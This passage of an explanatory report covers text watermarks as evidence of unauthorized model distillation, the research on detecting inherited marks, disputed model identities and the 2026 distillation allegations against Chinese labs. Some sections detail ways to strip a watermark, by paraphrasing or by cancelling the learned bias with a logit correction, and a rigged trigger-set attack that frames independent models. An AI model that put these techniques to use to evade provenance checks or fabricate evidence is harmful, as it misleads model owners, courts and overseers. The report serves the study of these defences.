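The full method has m rounds and starts with 2^m candidates. Each round uses a new set of 0s and 1s and eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds and a window of four tokens. Thirty rounds would require drawing over a billion candidates for each token, which is impractical, but a program can calculate the tournament's effect from the probabilities. To check a text, someone with the key averages the 0s and 1s of its tokens over all the rounds. The average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for marked text. In a trial covering nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, the watermark did not lower users' ratings, and Google adopted it for Gemini.

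### What a student can learn from marked text

Training a language model adjusts its weights so that each next token in the training text becomes more probable. If "pale" follows "a" more often in the text than in ordinary English, the student will write "pale" after "a" more often too. With a fixed key, the green list for a given window never changes, so the training text has the same bias every time the window recurs. SynthID-Text also favors the same tokens every time for a given key and window, although it is neutral when averaged over all seeds.

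However, the green lists for different windows are unrelated. A student that learns to prefer "pale" after "a" has learned nothing about which words are green after "the". It can inherit the bias only for windows that appear often in its training text. Longer windows recur less often, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible windows of one token but 2.5 billion of two. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a window had to make up more than about 0.005 per cent of the training text to pass on a clear bias.

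Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured how much of a watermark a student learns. They had Meta's open seven-billion-weight model, Llama 2, write 640,000 watermarked passages, then fine-tuned another copy on them. Besides green lists, they tested a scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It uses the key and the window to give each token a random number r between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Like SynthID-Text, it leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. The table gives the median p-value for passages of 200 tokens. Smaller values mean a stronger watermark.

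| Watermark | Tokens in window | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's scheme | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
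| Aaronson's scheme | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

With no window, the same tokens are green everywhere, and the student learned the mark almost completely. Each extra token in the window made the student's mark much weaker, although the teacher's text remained just as easy to detect. A short window therefore helps students inherit the mark, but under Aaronson's scheme it also makes the text more repetitive. With a window of two tokens, about a third of the three-token sequences in a passage were duplicates.

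A p-value of 0.1 or 0.3 for one passage is not convincing, but it is lower than the 0.5 expected from an unmarked model. Someone testing a suspected copy can also collect far more than 200 tokens from it.

Gu and colleagues also showed that an inherited watermark can harm the teacher's owner. They trained a student on watermarked answers from a version of Llama 2 that refused all the harmful questions in their test. The student gave harmful answers to 71 per cent of those questions, and its harmful answers carried the teacher's watermark with a median p-value of 0.002. Someone could do this deliberately to make the teacher appear responsible. Gu and colleagues advise against using text watermarks to blame a particular model for a text.

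### Testing a model for radioactivity

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested the student model as a whole instead of single passages. They call the trace that marked text leaves in a model trained on it "radioactivity". The teacher was Llama-2-chat and the student was the older Llama-1, each with seven billion weights. The teacher wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all, watermarked with a 25 per cent green list, a δ of 3 and a window of two tokens. They then fine-tuned the student on six mixtures in which the share of marked text ranged from none to all. The watermark did little harm to the training material, as the student's average score on four standard tests was 15.7 with fully marked text and 15.8 with none.

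The strength of the evidence depended on what the owner could inspect and what records they had kept. An owner with the student's weights can run marked text from the teacher through the student and check, at each position, whether the token it predicts next is green. This recreates the contexts in which the student would have learned the bias toward green tokens. An owner without the weights has to send prompts and examine the answers. Sander and colleagues counted only tokens whose window also appeared in marked text from the teacher, because the student could not have learned a bias for any other window.

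It also helped if the owner had kept the answers that the copier collected, because the owner could then test the student on the text it had trained on. Without those records, the owner had to generate new marked text of a similar kind.

| Owner's access | Owner has the copier's training answers | Owner does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Student's weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the text marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked, and below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% |
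| Student's answers only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Detection needs at least 10% marked |

Sander and colleagues think the most realistic case is that the owner lacks the records, since a copier can use anonymous accounts or hide among other customers. If the student is also available only through a service, the owner is in the weakest of the four positions. In that case, the test used about 1.5 million tokens of the student's output, of which 600,000 counted.

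Prompting the student with marked text can cause false alarms, because a language model often repeats phrases from its prompt, including the green tokens. Sander and colleagues at first counted each combination of window and token once, but did not exclude windows that appeared in the prompt. In the answers-only test, students that had never trained on marked text then got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which could lead an owner to accuse an innocent company. After they excluded those windows, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

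Even a correct detection shows only that a model was trained on marked text. It doesn't show who collected the text or whether they broke the owner's terms, and a developer may have taken marked text from the web without knowing it was marked.

### How much output the owner needs

A student can carry a detectable mark even if no single answer looks marked. With a 25 per cent green list, an independent model should choose green tokens 25 per cent of the time. If the student chooses them 26 per cent of the time, T tokens contain on average 0.01T more green ones than expected, so

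z = 0.01T / √(T · 0.25 · 0.75) ≈ 0.0231 · √T

The z-score reaches 4 at about 30,000 tokens if the student chooses green tokens 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. If the student chooses them 27 per cent of the time, about 7,500 tokens are enough, because doubling the excess over chance divides the required number by four. If half the tokens are green, as they might be in the teacher's text, 48 tokens are enough.

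These figures are for an average result, so chance would leave z below 4 about half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of passing the threshold at 26 per cent green, the owner needs about 60,000 tokens, each a distinct combination of window and token. Sander and colleagues could count only two tokens in five. At that rate the owner would need 150,000 tokens of output, or about 1,500 answers of 100 tokens each, which a paying customer could easily collect.

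More output makes the watermark easier to detect only if the student model has inherited its bias. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and tested 30,000 tokens from their answers. The average p-value for green lists was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. For students trained on marked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in other languages, which share few windows with English.

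Further training on unmarked text weakens the mark. In one test by Sander and colleagues, a second fine-tuning on text written by people raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which would still be strong evidence. But Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermark from their student models. These results are compatible because Gu and colleagues looked for the mark in separate passages, whereas Sander and colleagues had the model's weights and pooled many predictions.

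### Paraphrasing the text or cancelling the bias

Pan and colleagues tested a copier who rewrites the marked text before training on it, which Sander and colleagues did not. They also tried removing the bias from a student that had already been trained. Their teacher was GLM-4, a nine-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They used it to generate 200,000 questions and answers, then trained Llama-7b and a smaller student on them.

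With no attempt to remove the watermarks, both the green list and SynthID-Text left a very strong trace in the student model when they used a one-token window. With a two-token window, the green list was still easy to detect in a million tokens of output (p = 2 × 10⁻²³), but SynthID-Text was not (p = 0.58). With three tokens, neither was detectable. Pan and colleagues prompted the students with ordinary web text, so a test designed to find traces of the training data might have done better.

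To remove the mark, a copier can have another language model paraphrase all the training answers. The new wording breaks up the combinations of window and token that carry the bias. Pan and colleagues used Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. The student then learns from the paraphrased answers, including any mistakes the paraphraser introduced.

The second approach leaves the training text alone. The copier trains the student on the marked answers, estimates the bias it has inherited, and subtracts it whenever the student writes. The copier doesn't need the owner's key for this, and doesn't need to know which watermark the owner uses. They take all the places in the training text where a particular window occurs, such as the word "the", and compare what the student predicts there before and after training. Training changes these predictions for two reasons. What the student learned about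 the subject matter changes them differently in each sentence, so those changes largely cancel out in the average. The watermark favors the same tokens every time, so its effect remains. From this the copier gives each token v a score D(v), which is higher the more likely the token is to be one the watermark favors, and changes the student's logits to

new logit(v) = logit(v) − 2.5 · D(v)

The copier can also combine the two approaches by using the estimated bias to steer the paraphraser away from favored tokens. The table gives the results for Llama-7b with a one-token window. The p-values are for 30,000 tokens of output. MT-Bench is a test of written answers scored out of 10, and the student scored 2.64 before training.

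| | No removal | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, avoiding favored tokens | Bias cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, green list | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| p-value, SynthID-Text | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| MT-Bench, green list | 3.99 | 3.40 | 2.94 | 4.02 |
| MT-Bench, SynthID-Text | 4.24 | 3.05 | 2.84 | 4.12 |

Ordinary paraphrasing didn't fully remove the green-list mark, and the student lost 44 per cent of what it had gained from training, or 74 per cent when the mark was SynthID-Text. Steering the paraphraser removed the mark but reduced the student's skill even more. The paraphraser, Dipper, dates from 2023, so a copier with a better rewriting model would probably lose less. Cancelling the bias had almost no effect on the student's skill. It also took the least computing time, with about four hours of preparation on eight processors, compared with 32 to 37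 hours for paraphrasing. But it slows the student's writing by about seven thousandths of a second per token, or three and a half seconds for a 500-token answer.

Some of the watermark seems to remain after the copier cancels the bias, although Pan and colleagues conclude that cancelling it removes the watermark thoroughly. In their tests of the green list, the p-value was 0.099 with 10,000 tokens, 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. These correspond to z-scores of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2, which rise with the square root of the number of tokens, as expected if a small bias remains. If the trend continued, z would reach 4 at a little under 100,000 tokens. The copier could try to estimate the bias more accurately, and the owner could respond by collecting more output.

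The method also leaves the student's weights unchanged, so it works only while the copier controls the program that generates the answers. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the student without the correction and test for the watermark at full strength.

A copier can unintentionally weaken the watermark by training on text from several teachers. When Pan and colleagues took half of the training text from a teacher watermarked with a green list and half from one watermarked with SynthID-Text, the p-values rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green-list mark and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Adding more teachers, each with its own key, made the marks even harder to detect without making the student worse.

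### Newer tests and marks

Researchers at Meta have since tried to make inherited marks easier to find. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark intended both to identify text and to reveal unauthorised distillation. It uses Aaronson's rule but switches at random between two keys, because with a single key the model would always give the same answer to the same prompt.

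Some of the same researchers then developed a more sensitive test in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). A student's answers may reflect the watermark in many small ways that counting favored tokens misses. The test therefore compares the suspect's answers with answers that the teacher generates under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used in the service.

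For the comparison, they use a small unmarked language model as a probe. They calculate how its weights would have to change to make a given set of answers more probable. This produces a long list of numbers, called a gradient, for the suspect and for each key. Most of each gradient reflects the subject matter and the style of the answers, so they remove the 100 main directions in which the gradients of unmarked models vary. They then measure how closely the remainder of the suspect's gradient aligns with that of each key. If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the real key is no more likely to come first than any decoy. With M decoys, the p-value is

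p = (1 + the number of decoys that align at least as well as the real key) / (M + 1)

This calculation needs no assumption about how often a model picks particular words. But with 999 decoys, p can't be lower than 0.001. To match the p of three in 100,000 that corresponds to a z of 4, the owner would need more than 30,000 decoys, and the teacher would have to generate a full set of answers for each.

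For each window length, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on mathematical reasoning written by a watermarked teacher. When they allowed one false alarm in a thousand, their test detected 79 per cent of the students with a one-token window and 45 per cent with a three-token window. The earlier test by Sander and colleagues detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. In a smaller comparison using SynthID-Text with a three-token window, the new test detected 78 per cent of students and the old one 4 per cent. Pan and colleagues may therefore have found no SynthID-Text trace in their students because their test was too weak to detect it.

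The new test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text was marked. It also worked poorly when the owner's questions covered a different subject from the training text. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and with a three-token window, it detected 83 per cent of one group of students using mathematics problems similar to their training text, but only 4 per cent using programming problems. Compressing a student slightly or training it further by reinforcement learning made little difference, but fine-tuning it on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to chance. The mark was still in the fine-tuned students' weights, and a test using the copier's own training text could usually find it. Chang and colleagues assume by default that the copier doesn't know about the watermark and uses the answers unchanged, which is optimistic when companies announce their watermarks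 publicly.

Two other papers from 2026 put the mark in something other than individual word choices. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* proposes rewriting the teacher's reasoning before the customer sees it, so that students inherit a recognisable feature without making either model less accurate. *Asking Back* puts the mark in the way the teacher interacts with the user. When a program paraphrased the users' prompts, the share of the teacher's answers with the stronger version of the mark fell from 91 to 60 per cent. The paper did not test the more obvious attack, in which the copier rewrites the answers.

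A copier can also use the teacher only to grade the student's outputs, so the student is never trained on the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that the grades alone can pass on a watermark. The student develops particular patterns in how it presents answers and solves problems. These patterns remain detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove them weaken them.

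### The watermark in Claude's text

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude. It published a help page on 10 August, which SiliconANGLE covered in *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and explained the method in a post on 14 August. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which the company adopted to comply with the European Union's AI Act. In July Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which commits it to marking the text its models write. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region.

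Models launched on or after 2 August 2026 carry the watermark from the start, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that the company had also added it to many older models by December. Six of these may not reliably watermark their text if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. A copier could exploit this, but only by training on the output of an older model.

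The watermark can't identify a customer. According to Anthropic's post, neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, their organisation or the conversation. If a student did inherit the mark, it would identify Claude as the source of the text but not the account that collected it. DAWN's separate list for each account was meant to identify the account.

Neither the post nor the support page mentions distillation. Both describe the watermark as a way to estimate whether Claude helped to write a text, and the support page adds that even a detected mark is not conclusive, because someone may have used Claude only to translate or proofread. Anthropic could also use its key to test a suspected student, but whether the test would work depends on details that the company has not disclosed. The post says that the key and "a few words that come before" determine each choice. If this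 window of preceding words is four tokens long, as in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, it is longer than any that Pan and colleagues or Chang and colleagues tested with SynthID-Text. The mark is also sparser in code, which might be one of the things a copier most wants to learn from Claude.

Outsiders have had difficulty detecting the watermark even in Claude itself. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to detect it without the key, as reported in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026). He first used a published test for green-list watermarks, which other researchers had found also detects SynthID-Text. He ran it on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and found no watermark. He then designed a test that measured how much the model's choice among four fruits depended on the digits it had just written. The effect was large in Fable and small in two older Claude models that did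 not yet carry the watermark. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed an equally large effect. After Anthropic marked the two older models, one of them showed the effect too, without any refusals, which makes the watermark a more likely explanation.

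Answers that copiers collected before Anthropic began marking a model do not carry the watermark, including those at issue in the allegations it published earlier in 2026. For answers collected since then, most outsiders could not check a claim that a student model had inherited the watermark, because Anthropic holds the key and offers its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. The detector examines pieces of text, but the trace in a student may appear only when someone with the key pools many thousands of tokens and excludes the repeated ones.

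## When an innocent model is accused

For one of DAWN's lists of 109 pictures, the binomial formula puts the risk of accusing an independent model at about two in 10²⁶, assuming the model has a one in ten chance of matching each false label. If the false labels were plausible enough to raise that chance to three in ten, the risk would be about six in a million.

### Models that make the same mistakes

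Separately built models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

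These were exams rather than watermark tests. Shared mistakes directly threaten fingerprinting, which relies on a model's natural quirks, but they threaten a trigger set much less if the owner drew its labels at random. A trigger set is less protected when its labels follow a pattern, as with DAWN's shuffled top answers or the single target label of an entangled watermark.

Liu and colleagues measured how often independent models matched honestly made trigger sets. On CIFAR-10, the highest rate for DAWN was 1 per cent, well below chance, because an accurate model usually gives an ordinary picture its correct label. Dataset inference, a fingerprinting method that checks for signs that a suspect model was trained on the owner's data, did far worse. The highest-scoring innocent model got 90 on its scale, while the lowest-scoring real copy got 73. An innocent model trained on similar data can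 therefore score higher than a real copy.

An owner can estimate the error rate by experiment instead of assuming it. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. The first group shows what to expect from a distilled model, and the second what to expect from an independent one. In a small study with one teacher and one student design, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 2 per cent. An owner who screened a hundred innocent models at that level would still expect to accuse two.

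### An accuser who prepares the evidence

All these calculations assume an honest owner. Liu and colleagues studied a dishonest one, who wants to claim models that other people built independently.

The attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. An alteration that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. Suppose the bird company alters a hundred photographs until several of its own classifiers all give the same wrong answers. It registers the pictures and the wrong labels as its trigger set, with a time stamp. Two years later, a rival launches a classifier that it developed without copying the company's, and the company accuses it of copying. The judge confirms that the labels are wrong, that the company registered them first, and that both models give the registered answers. The claim succeeds even though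 the company never planted a watermark in its model.

The time stamp doesn't prevent this, because the accuser needs no access to the rival's model, which may not exist yet. The binomial formula doesn't help either, because the accuser has fitted the pictures to the labels instead of drawing the labels at random. But the accuser does need training data similar to the rival's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

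All 16 schemes that Liu and colleagues surveyed use a trigger set or an equivalent, and the attack applies to all of them in principle. The researchers tested it on six. Because a judge has to decide how many matches count as proof, the researchers tried several thresholds. The strictest was the lowest match rate among real copies, and a middle one averaged the rates of copies and independent models. The table gives percentages for five of the schemes on CIFAR-10, in the case least favorable to the accuser, where the two models differed in both design and training data.

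| Scheme | Independent models, honest test | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold | Independent model, rigged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's trigger set | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Jia's entangled watermark | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Trigger hidden in ordinary-looking pictures | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Fingerprint made of adversarial examples | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

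At the middle threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues write that only the hidden-trigger scheme resisted them at the strictest threshold, but their figures show that DAWN also did in the case above. The hidden-trigger scheme resisted on two datasets because its threshold there was 100 per cent, which would also miss any real copy that had lost a single watermark answer. At the middle threshold, an accuser whose own model was only 75 per cent accurate could still claim a rival's model that was 86 per cent accurate.

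They also attacked Rekognition, Amazon's commercial service for analysing faces, without knowing its design or training data. It gave the registered wrong answer for 68 per cent of the pictures, which was above the strictest threshold for every scheme. Random guessing would have matched about half, because there were only two possible labels, so the result is less striking than the ones for ten classes. A judge who followed the rules would still have ruled against Amazon.

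Some fingerprinting methods compare two models' outputs without requiring any mistakes. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, attacked three of these methods using pictures so easy that any competent model classifies them correctly and with high confidence. On photographs of dogs, one method put real copies at an average distance of 0.108 from the original. An independent model was 0.131 away in the honest test but 0.093 away in the rigged one, closer than the average copy. Their remedy requires the owner to choose a signature in advance and adjust the test pictures until the owner's model produces it. This stopped every false claim in their own experiments, but it still needs testing by people trying to break it.

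### What a judge can check

The judge's most useful check is to train several independent models and run the accuser's trigger set on them. If their outputs also match the trigger labels, the trigger set can't distinguish copies from innocent models, and the judge should reject it. This also catches faulty trigger sets from honest owners, whose labels may happen to be common mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could use repeated disputes to learn about the judge's models and design trigger pictures on which those models don't match the labels, so the judge should limit disputes or charge for them.

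This check depends on the accuser registering the pictures before the rival's model appears. Otherwise, the accuser can query that model and find alterations that fool it alone. The judge's models then won't match, and the rival's model will look like the only copy. Liu and colleagues knew of no model that its owner had registered with a time stamp.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the trigger set. That suits a scheme like Adi's, but every owner would have to involve the judge before selling a model, even though few would ever have a dispute. It can't work for DAWN, because its trigger pictures come from customers. Customers could sign their queries to stop the owner from altering them later, but a dishonest owner could recruit an accomplice as a customer.

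Honest developers can also protect themselves from false accusations by training their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which would still exceed the middle threshold in Adi's scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy by about three points, and such training takes between three and 30 times as long as ordinary training. It seems unfair to expect every honest developer to accept these drawbacks.

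### Marked text on public pages

With text watermarks, an innocent developer can face an accusation even if the owner is honest and the test works perfectly. People post chatbot answers on websites, and other developers collect those pages as training data. A model trained on them may acquire a real trace of the watermark, called radioactivity, even if its developer never queried the owner's service. This is a practical concern with Claude's watermark, because much of the text Claude has written since August 2026 carries it.

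One of the companies accused of distillation says that unmarked chatbot text has already spread this way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek says that it trained the underlying base model on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

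This explanation is plausible but convenient for DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check it because the company has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the statement but gives the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data. Among other gaps, the graders found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data used to turn the base model into R1.

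Marked pages scattered through a large web crawl may leave too faint a trace to detect. In the weakest position that Sander and colleagues tested, an owner could detect the trace only if at least 10 per cent of the training text was marked. In ordinary web text, people's own use of the words a watermark favours would dilute the bias. The risk of a false accusation is greater if a developer fine-tunes a model on a public collection of chatbot answers that someone else gathered, since most of that text could be marked. More sensitive tests will catch more copiers, but they will also pick up fainter traces from public sources.

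### From a trace to a breach

After a positive test, an owner might claim that the suspect model learned from marked text, that its developer collected the text from the owner's service, or that the developer broke a contract or the law. The test is direct evidence only for the first claim. Even to support that claim, the owner should show that the same test is negative for models known to be independent, and that decoy keys don't produce a positive result on the suspect model. It would also help to test other developers' models from the same period, because if many of them carry the trace, public web pages are a likely source.

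To show that the developer queried the service, the owner needs records of which accounts sent the queries, what the queries contained, who paid, and what connects the accounts to the developer. Anthropic's public accusation in February 2026 relied on this kind of evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that the company cited more than 16 million exchanges and thousands of allegedly fraudulent accounts. But such records don't by themselves show what happened to the answers, since a rival may query a model only to compare it with its own.

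Access records and a watermark could be more convincing together. An owner who kept the answers sent to the suspected accounts could test whether the student's bias is stronger on those answers than on similar marked text sent to other customers. If the student picked up the bias from general web pages, it should be no stronger on the suspected accounts' answers, unless the account holders had published them. The most sensitive version of this test needs the student's weights. Chang and colleagues call it idealised because someone who can only query the student can't run it.

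A watermark could help to settle what a model learned from, but whether the developer did anything wrong depends on facts that no test of the model can measure. To prove a breach of contract, the owner must show which terms applied, who had agreed to them and what they prohibited. Someone who found the answers on a public website may never have agreed to any terms. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies violated terms of use by using proxies and shared subscriptions to get round restrictions. China's commerce ministry calls the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

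*DistDNA* (2026), which presents a method for recognising language models from their answers, similarly advises anyone making a serious accusation to find supporting documents or evidence from the weights, state how uncertain the result is, and give the accused a way to contest it. The paper notes that mistakes are especially likely when the true source is not among the models that the investigator compares with the suspect.

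### Models that give another model's name

A model that identifies itself as a competitor's product is not proof of distillation, though people often take it as a sign. The survey *Some models don’t identify with their official name* asked 102 models questions such as "Who are you?" Its results section counts 38 that named another model at least once, though its introduction gives 36. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and said in another that DeepSeek had developed it, so anyone who treats such answers as proof of copying would also have to conclude that Anthropic copied DeepSeek.

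Training on another model's answers can pass on its name, but so can training on web pages that contain chatbot conversations. A language model can give its own name reliably only if its developer supplies it, in training or in its instructions. One commenter on the survey points out that some models trained on text from before 2022, and never given a name, identify themselves as Siri or Alexa. They presumably learned from public text that AI assistants usually have these names.

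Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models claimed to be other models. Their outputs differed from those of the models they claimed to be, so the researchers attributed the mistakes to hallucination instead of copying. This comparison is good evidence against rebranding, where a company sells someone else's model under a new name. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another model's answers can still write differently from it.

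A model's answer about its name also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used indirect prompts, including one that asked the model to imagine a film detective revealing who had made it. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a false identity ranged from zero to 82 per cent. The most common false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which could result from either distillation or those companies' prominence on the web. Krishna and Jain describe their results as correlative and not as concrete evidence of distillation.

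Giving the correct name does not prove a model innocent either. The rate of direct false claims fell from 61 to 11 per cent between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74 to 14 per cent between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the companies may have trained the newer versions more firmly to identify themselves correctly. A copier could do the same without removing anything else the model had learned from its teacher.

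## The 2026 distillation allegations

The American companies that accused Chinese rivals of distillation in 2026 publicly cited records of who had queried their models, not tests of the rivals' models. On 23 February Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it accused them of evading its regional restrictions as well as breaking its terms of service. According to Anthropic, they got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of unrelated customers.

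| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the accounts wanted from Claude | What Anthropic says linked them to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
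| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

If these records are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the queries, which a watermark could not show. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them. Its post contains no logs or account lists, and its only sample prompt is an approximation. Anthropic says that unnamed industry partners saw the same activity in some cases, but outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

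The records on MiniMax come closest to showing how the answers were used. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. 13 million exchanges is more than a rival would need to compare the new model with its own, though a comparison could explain the switch.

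MiniMax made most of the exchanges, so the combined total is a poor guide to how much data the other two companies collected. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion. CNAS argues that the exchanges would exceed this by orders of magnitude even when divided among the three companies. But DeepSeek's accounts made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. At the average length, these would contain between one and four billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's would contain more than a hundred billion.

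### From company complaints to government policy

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil its models, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI said most of the activity it saw came from China and some from Russia. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

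On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Lawfare's writers doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, which TechRadar covered in *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

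In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The allegation was again about accounts, and it did not include a published test showing that Alibaba's Qwen models had learned from Claude.

### Bessent's "watermarks"

On 21 July US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found American models' "watermarks" in Chinese systems. This was a different kind of claim because it was about the finished models. If he used the word as researchers do, he meant that someone had tested a Chinese model for a mark planted by an American company and found it.

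Nobody appears to have published the method behind the statement, including the mark, the models tested or the false-alarm rate. Bessent's other remarks that day suggest that the investigation was unfinished. He told Fox Business that the White House was going to examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property, as Wheatley reported in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He said sanctions could follow "if we see" theft.

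Bessent cannot have meant the text watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in August. Anthropic applied it to models launched from 2 August and later added it to older ones. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, the Chinese model then attracting the most attention, days before Bessent spoke. Any Claude text that Moonshot used to train it would have been written before that watermark existed.

Gemini is a possible exception, since Google had adopted SynthID-Text for it by 2024. Google could have tested a Chinese model for that mark before July but does not appear to have published such a test. If Gemini's watermark uses the four-token window from Google DeepMind's experiments, the trace in a student model would also be hard to find. Another American company might have used an undisclosed mark, or Bessent may have been using the word loosely for resemblances such as an earlier Kimi model identifying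 itself as Claude. Without a published test, his statement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's account records, because Anthropic at least described how it reached its conclusion.

### The industry letter and Beijing's counter-accusation

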